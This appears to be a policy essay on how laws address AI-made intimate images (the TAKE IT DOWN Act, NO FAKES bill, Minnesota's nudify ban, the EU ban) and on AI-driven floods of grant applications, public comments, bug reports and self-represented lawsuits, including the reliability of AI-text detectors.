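The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers both real and fabricated intimate images. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI, other software or any other technological means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. Because the definition depends on the image and lists AI only as an example, removing the mention of AI would not change what it covers.

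Anyone who knowingly publishes such a forgery of an adult online without her consent can get up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to harm her or did, that she had not voluntarily exposed in public what the picture shows, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. The rule for real pictures is nearly the same, except that she must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody took or obtained the picture. A forgery has no such moment, so adding the word "fake" to an older law might not have worked.

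For images of minors, the maximum sentence is three years in prison, and prosecutors must prove intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The new offence leaves child pornography to existing law, which carries much heavier penalties. But federal law defines child pornography by sexually explicit conduct, so a fake that only shows a child undressed may not qualify. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act covers altered images of children that may fall outside existing definitions.

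The act still punishes only publishing a picture or threatening to publish it. It would not have covered the Minnesota man if he kept his pictures private. It also applies only to pictures of identifiable people, so it doesn't cover images of invented children.

### Removal within 48 hours

The second part of the act applies to websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post. They must give people a way to request the removal of an intimate picture published without their consent. A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

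A removal duty helps most with pictures that stay online for years. It helps less in a school, where a picture can go round several classes in a morning. The duty's limit to "identical copies" is also a weakness, and AI makes it worse. The duty was better suited to a time when people copied a single photograph, because a platform can recognize exact copies automatically. Now a harasser with an app can make a new picture in seconds, and the victim has to find and report each one.

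The criminal offences applied as soon as the president signed the act in May 2025, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rules, which the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing on 19 May 2026. The commission also warned twelve "nudify" websites, which offer to undress people in photographs, that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). Even if these sites obey, a woman can request a picture's removal only if she knows it exists, and the sites can go on making others.

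In September the FTC was still asking the public for complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a penalty. Six months is a short time for a federal case, so the lack of a penalty is weak evidence that the rules have failed. Platforms may also be removing pictures without being sued.

### Too much removal?

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for a federal criminal law, supported the criminal part of the act but opposed the removal part as too broad and too easy to misuse. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a fine of $53,088, while the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Even if the platform sees only a 1% chance that a picture is unlawful and that the commission would act, the expected fine is $531, far more than the platform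 earns from one picture. Smaller companies without lawyers to examine each request have the most reason to delete every picture they are asked to remove.

American copyright law, which has a similar system, lets people contest the removal of material they posted and makes anyone who knowingly files a false claim liable. The TAKE IT DOWN Act includes neither protection. Its exception for matters of public concern also appears only in the criminal part, so a news site that hosts users' videos could have to consider removing a picture even if posting it wasn't a crime under the act. Encrypted messaging is another problem because the act exempts email but does not expressly exempt messaging services that can't see what their users send.

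President Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The law covers only intimate images, so a request to remove a critical article about him would be invalid. But the commission decides which platforms to pursue, so Dickinson's worry about selective enforcement applies here.

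Supporters can reply that only the person in the picture, or someone acting for her, may make a request, and that wrongly deleting a nude usually harms the public less than wrongly deleting a news report. In *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, Barrington (2025) accepts that the act is too broad and open to misuse, but defends its basic idea that someone who appears in a synthetic picture should be able to have it removed. She also argues that technology companies emphasize free expression to avoid responsibility for harm. The strongest reply is that a court order would come months after the picture had spread. Adding a right to object and a penalty for false requests would answer much of the criticism while keeping the 48-hour deadline. Platforms do not have to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so nobody knows how common wrongful removal is.

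### A right to one's own likeness

The NO FAKES Act would go well beyond sexual images. The bill would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, and platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It has exceptions for parody, news and documentaries. The bill would cover realistic replicas of a person, which its 2025 version defined as computer-generated but not necessarily made with AI. That would include a cloned voice in an advertisement or a fraudulent phone call.

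The bill includes the objection procedure that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. NetChoice, an industry group, calls that procedure unworkable and says the bill would still give platforms a financial reason to remove too much. It has a point about the incentive, because a platform that makes no good-faith effort could owe up to $750,000 for each copy or other embodiment of an unauthorized work. YouTube and TikTok support the bill anyway. Large platforms can afford systems for handling such claims, which fits Dickinson's argument about compliance costs, but that may not be why they support the bill.

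The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although senators from both parties said it still needed work on free speech. In July the bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate (Siler 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*), and no vote seems to have followed.

A property right suits an actor who wants to be paid for the use of her face, but it is an awkward remedy for someone in a fabricated nude, such as a pupil who wants the picture gone. The bill would also ban products and services designed primarily to create unauthorized deepfakes, which might help the pupil more. Grok would probably fall outside that ban, since undressing people in photos is only one of many things it could do.

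### Minnesota's ban on tools

Minnesota's ban, which took effect on 1 August 2026, has no such limit. It forbids companies to let people use a website, app or other service to "nudify" a picture, which the law defines as realistically showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition does not mention AI, so whether the ban applies depends on what the service can do. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows nudification, and victims can sue.

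Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the company can owe that penalty even if it was not careless. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a day to undress someone with an image generator, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them. Ten attempts succeed, and the company could owe $5 million for that day. It might stop editing pictures of people. The Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in 1959 out of a similar concern that a seller who was liable for every obscene book would stock only the books he had read.

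The law also uses the list of intimate parts in the state's sex crime statute, which includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. That wording could cover many of the swimwear pictures from the Grok episode, but perhaps also a realistic joke image of a senator in swimming trunks. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the undressing apps and Grok but considers the law far too broad and plainly unconstitutional.

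xAI sued in late July. The attorney general answered that the company had conceded the state's compelling interest in blocking such images, that it could adjust its tool, and that any free speech rights at stake belonged to its users. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether it would probably win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

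On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It had refused to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law because a challenger had waited too long, but delay evidently was not decisive this time. xAI says Grok now has "rigorous protections", and the company has begun suing users who get round them.

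### Naming AI in Europe

Britain's government announced in December 2025 that it would ban tools designed to undress people in images. It had already proposed an offence for AI models made to produce sexual abuse images of children. Like the NO FAKES Act, the ban depends on what a tool is designed to do, so it is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing but does little about a general image generator.

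The EU's ban names AI. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or supply an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as one reason that such systems "enable abuse at scale". The ban also covers a general AI system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban was not in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the member states and the European Parliament added it the following spring.

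That last condition is the main difference from Minnesota. A provider whose filter fails ten times a day can defend itself by showing that its safeguards match the state of the art and that it corrects the failures people report. The regulation suggests removing such images from training data, training the model to refuse, and checking its output. It excludes cartoons, medical uses and pictures in which intimate parts stay covered, so it would not cover many of the swimwear pictures. The ban is days old and has no enforcement record.

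Fabricated sexual images are a stronger case for naming AI than fraud or hacking. Professional thieves will find another tool, but many of the people who make these images are pupils and acquaintances acting on impulse, who may not bother if it takes an evening and a powerful computer. A ban on convenient tools can therefore restore part of the old practical barrier, though people can still download open models and remove the safeguards. The regulation requires providers to anticipate only those ways round their safeguards that need no significant technical modification.

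Europe still needs laws about the images themselves, because the rule doesn't cover private users. It bans "deployers" from using AI for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of that word, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, leaves out anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A boy who uses an undressing app on a classmate doesn't break the AI Act, although the company that sells the app does. A separate directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share the images he makes.

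## Floods of applications, comments and reports

Grant applications, bug reports and lawsuits become a problem when there are too many for the people who have to read them. A single one usually injures no one, and many do some good, whereas a single fabricated nude can injure someone. Many institutions never limited how many submissions they would accept, because the effort of writing them kept the numbers down. AI has removed much of that effort.

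The damage can start suddenly once an office receives more applications than it can read. An office that can read 100 a week has no lasting backlog if it gets 95. If it gets 110, the backlog grows by ten a week and passes 500 within a year, even though each application is no worse. This is closer than fraud is to what McKenna and Hartzog call "scale is different".

Some institutions can turn submissions away or hire more people to read them. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld got about five times its usual number of stories, many of them from chatbots, and stopped accepting any for a while. It could also have hired more editors. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) contrasts the magazine with the American federal courts, which generally can't turn cases away and get new judgeships only when Congress creates them.

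### Twenty-two million comments

American agencies normally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider the relevant ones. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of them were fake. Reading all 22 million at one minute each would have taken one official about 180 years of full-time work.

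The fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that paid more than $4 million, or about 50 cents per comment, to marketing firms that produced 8.5 million fake comments, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Millions of real people had their names and details attached to opinions they had never expressed (Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* gives the number as 8.5 million). On the other side, one college student in California used simple software to submit about 7.7 million fake comments.

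None of this required a language model. AI would mainly vary the wording, which would make it harder for officials to group copies of one template and read the argument once.

Existing law reached some of those responsible, but slowly. In May 2021 three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The agreement came more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal, and the amount was roughly what the campaign had spent on fake comments. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers had known about the fraud.

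Officials are not supposed to count comments as votes, so a million copies of one argument should carry no more weight than a single copy. If an agency followed this rule, fake comments would do little harm beyond taking up time to sort. The agency could also check identities. A confirmation email would have alerted many of the people whose names the marketing firms used. A stricter check, such as asking for an official document, would exclude anyone who lacks one and deter, for example, a nurse who wants to describe unsafe staffing without her employer finding out. Strict checks suit petitions, where the number of real supporters matters, better than requests for evidence.

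### Two rules in one notice

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, adopted a rule that names AI and, at the same time, a limit on the number of applications. In a notice on 30 July 2025, it cited evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round (NIH, 2025).

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has not considered an application to be the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. Applicants may still use AI for limited help. If NIH detects AI use after awarding a grant, it can refer the case for a misconduct inquiry, withhold future awards or end the grant. The other rule limits each lead investigator to six applications per calendar year, not counting training and conference grants. Applications sent before the rule took effect didn't count, so 2026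 was the first full year of the cap, according to Ohio State University's guidance for its researchers.

NIH can enforce its six-application cap against an investigator who submits 40 just by counting them. To apply the AI rule, it has to work out how much of each application a machine wrote. The AI rule wouldn't apply if the investigator wrote all 40 with the help of a large staff, even though reviewers would have just as much to read. But the cap doesn't stop an investigator from submitting six applications generated by a chatbot.

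The rules also serve different purposes. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says that large numbers of applications strain the agency's reviewers and may undermine originality. The cap protects the reviewers' time. The AI rule is meant to protect originality, but it does so imperfectly, because a detector examines prose and NIH wants original ideas. A scientist who has an original idea but lets a model write it up breaks the rule, while one who gets an idea from a chatbot and writes it up herself will probably pass.

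A cap on applications per person can still let the total grow. Suppose that ten of 1,000 investigators send 40 applications each and the rest send two, for a total of 2,380. A cap of six cuts the total by 14%, to 2,040. If AI then leads all 1,000 investigators to send four each, the total rises to 4,000 without anyone reaching the cap. NIH expected its cap to affect relatively few people, so it is mainly a defence against extreme cases.

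Some of those people will be honest researchers with good reasons to apply often. UC Davis warned that the cap could hurt scientists whose salaries come mostly from grants, especially if funders make fewer and smaller awards. A revised version of a rejected application also counts toward the limit of six. So does an application led jointly with other investigators, which may make senior scientists less willing to share the lead with junior ones.

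NIH doesn't appear to have published results for either rule. At least one university relies on applicants' word that they followed the AI rule. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application or any section of it.

### How far to trust a detector

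NIH also said it would use the latest technology to detect AI-written applications. The best detectors have become quite good at recognizing AI writing in ordinary prose. Shah and Levy cite a 2025 benchmark by Jabarian and Imas in which the commercial detector Pangram almost never flagged human writing as AI-written and missed 0.5% to 3.8% of AI writing.

Detectors can do much worse on specialized text. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a newer version of Pangram on mathematical proofs written by AI, and the detector caught only 32% of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of legal complaints, depending on how Stanford researchers configured it. A low error rate on essays is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on grant applications full of chemistry and budget tables.

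Mixed authorship is even harder to detect. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-written, but one detector's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts. NIH's rule covers applications with some AI-written sections, so it depends on these harder judgements. The rule also requires a yes or no, while *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) measures AI use in grant abstracts on a scale from 0 to 1.

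The admissions study also found a higher rate of false alarms per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written sections, and an application has ten sections. If the errors are independent, the detector will flag about 5% of human-written applications. An investigator who writes six such applications in a year will have a 26% chance of having at least one flagged.

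AI detectors' false alarms are probably not independent, since they depend partly on a person's style. If so, fewer people get flagged than if the errors were independent, but the same people get flagged repeatedly. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarizes a 2023 study that tested seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. Nearly 98% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector, while essays by native speakers rarely caused false alarms. Those detectors are now old. Turnitin, which sells a detector, has said that its own shows a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words.

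*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, which changed the style but not the author or content. The edits shifted the scores of 7 of 13 detectors by enough to matter in practice, raising the AI score on some detectors and lowering it on others. A scientist who pays an editor to correct her English could therefore get a higher or lower AI score depending on which detector NIH uses. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) also describes anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

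According to that paper, detectors are also unfair because they give only a verdict and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, which the accused can dispute. An innocent applicant has nothing specific to answer and can at best produce old drafts. Someone who did use AI can often avoid detection by having another program paraphrase the text.

### Paid reports of software flaws

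Curl is a free program for transferring data, and a huge number of devices contain it. From April 2019, its developers ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported security flaws. In his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), project leader Daniel Stenberg announced that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

He had complained in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports described real flaws. Three or four people typically examined each report, and each could spend from half an hour to a few hours on it. If three people spend an hour each on each report, the team does 60 hours of work for every real flaw it learns about.

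Stenberg first tried rules aimed at AI. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had used it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

A ban on AI would also have excluded useful reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The team lacked the time to tell these from made-up ones, and asking who or what had written a report didn't help it do so.

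Ending the payments meant that an invented report could no longer earn its sender anything. Suppose such a report had a 1% chance of earning a $1,000 bounty, making it worth $10 on average. That is poor pay for a day spent inventing a plausible flaw, but good pay for five minutes with a chatbot. The developers wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Honest researchers who relied on the payments lose income, and curl's users may also be worse off if some of those researchers now look for flaws in other software instead.

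A refundable deposit might have allowed the bounty to continue. Suppose the bounty is $1,000 and each reporter pays a $20 deposit, which is returned if the flaw is real. Someone with a 1% chance of success would lose an average of $9.80 per report, while a careful researcher with a 50% chance would still make an average of $490. As with spam, a small cost per attempt can make a business that depends on a tiny success rate unprofitable. But $20 is a lot for a student in a poor country, and somebody who only wants to warn the developers may not bother if they have to pay.

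### Lawsuits without lawyers

In the United States, people have had the right to bring a federal civil case without a lawyer since 1789. Few used it, because a complaint has to identify the court's authority, a legal theory and enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. According to Shah and Levy, self-represented people accounted for about 11% of non-prisoner federal civil cases from 2005 to 2022, or roughly 23,000 a year. In fiscal year 2025 they accounted for 16.8%, or 41,490 cases. By May 2026 that year's count had reached 29,323, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

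Each case also produces more court record entries. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were adding 158% more entries per court in their first six months than before AI. This increase combines an 87% rise in the number of cases with a 38% rise in entries per case. Cases with lawyers also generated 23% more entries each. Yet cases took no longer to finish, so the courts have somehow absorbed the extra work so far.

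Shah and Levy offer evidence that AI caused the increase, but don't claim to have proved it. The increase followed two decades of stability, occurred in nearly every state, and was concentrated in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work. They also ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed between 2019 and 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026.

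Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the increase in self-represented cases could instead come from household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers, and from falling federal enforcement. Debt doesn't fit the figures well, because the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled to about 39,000. Weaker enforcement is more plausible, since people may sue when an agency no longer does it for them. But the response dates the agencies' retreat to 2025, and the share of self-represented cases had already jumped the year before.

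AI use looks even more common in state courts, which handle most American cases. In Santa Clara County, California, 72% of complaints by self-represented people in 2026 showed signs of AI, up from 19% in 2024, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). So did about a third of complaints by lawyers. These figures exclude debt collection cases. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations.

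### Access or overload?

Many of the new filings may be claims that people would once have had but not pursued. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that people never pursue most of their legal claims because it is too expensive and difficult. The National Center for State Courts gives the example of a homeowner in Arkansas who paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom he never built. A lawyer may cost too much for a claim of that size, but a chatbot wrote her a decent petition that needed only minor changes. The expense and difficulty of suing saved courts time partly by letting contractors like this one keep the money.

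It is less clear whether the new plaintiffs get anything. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without them, although the AI-flagged ones cited more law. Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. Both findings can be right, because only about 14% of the complaints Cohen-Sasson studied were flagged, so a difference of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by about one point. The gap doesn't show that AI makes complaints worse, since people whom lawyers have turned away may be more likely to ask a chatbot.

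Shah and Levy report that settlements within six months of filing rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Judges dismissed about two and a half extra cases for each extra settlement. Some defendants may have settled weak claims just to get rid of them. Even so, a rule that kept out all the new cases would have denied settlements to several hundred people per quarter.

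Raising the filing fee is the crudest way to reduce the number of cases. Filing a federal case costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, and courts can waive it for the poorest. At $1,000, someone slightly above the limit for a waiver might give up a good claim. A debt collection agency would pay, and could often recover the money from the people it sued. Such agencies may also be using AI to write complaints, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, and they often win because the debtor never responds. The fee is also charged only for the first document, so raising it would not reduce the growing number of motions in each case. A limit on motions or pages would do that more directly.

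An annual cap like NIH's would hardly help courts. A cap works when a few people file a great deal, but Cohen-Sasson found that the AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from people filing for the first time in his sample. For the same reason, courts can't solve the problem by using their existing power to make people who habitually file baseless suits ask permission before filing another.

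A rule against AI-written complaints would burden people without lawyers most, and judges would have to enforce it with detectors that can flag as few as 10% or as many as 98% of the same documents. False citations already give courts a better target, because they waste a judge's time whether a person or an AI invented them. A clerk can check whether a cited case exists without knowing whether AI wrote the complaint, and software could do this for every filing at little cost.

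Cases that cite real law still need a decision. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) takes its title from a warning that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal gave litigants in October 2026. Shah and Levy suggest increasing the courts' capacity instead, by sending simple cases to magistrate judges or relaxing the guidance that stops federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Sending cases to magistrate judges helps only if they have time to spare. Letting judges draft with AI would speed up the writing, but a judge would still have to read both sides' documents and decide whom to believe.
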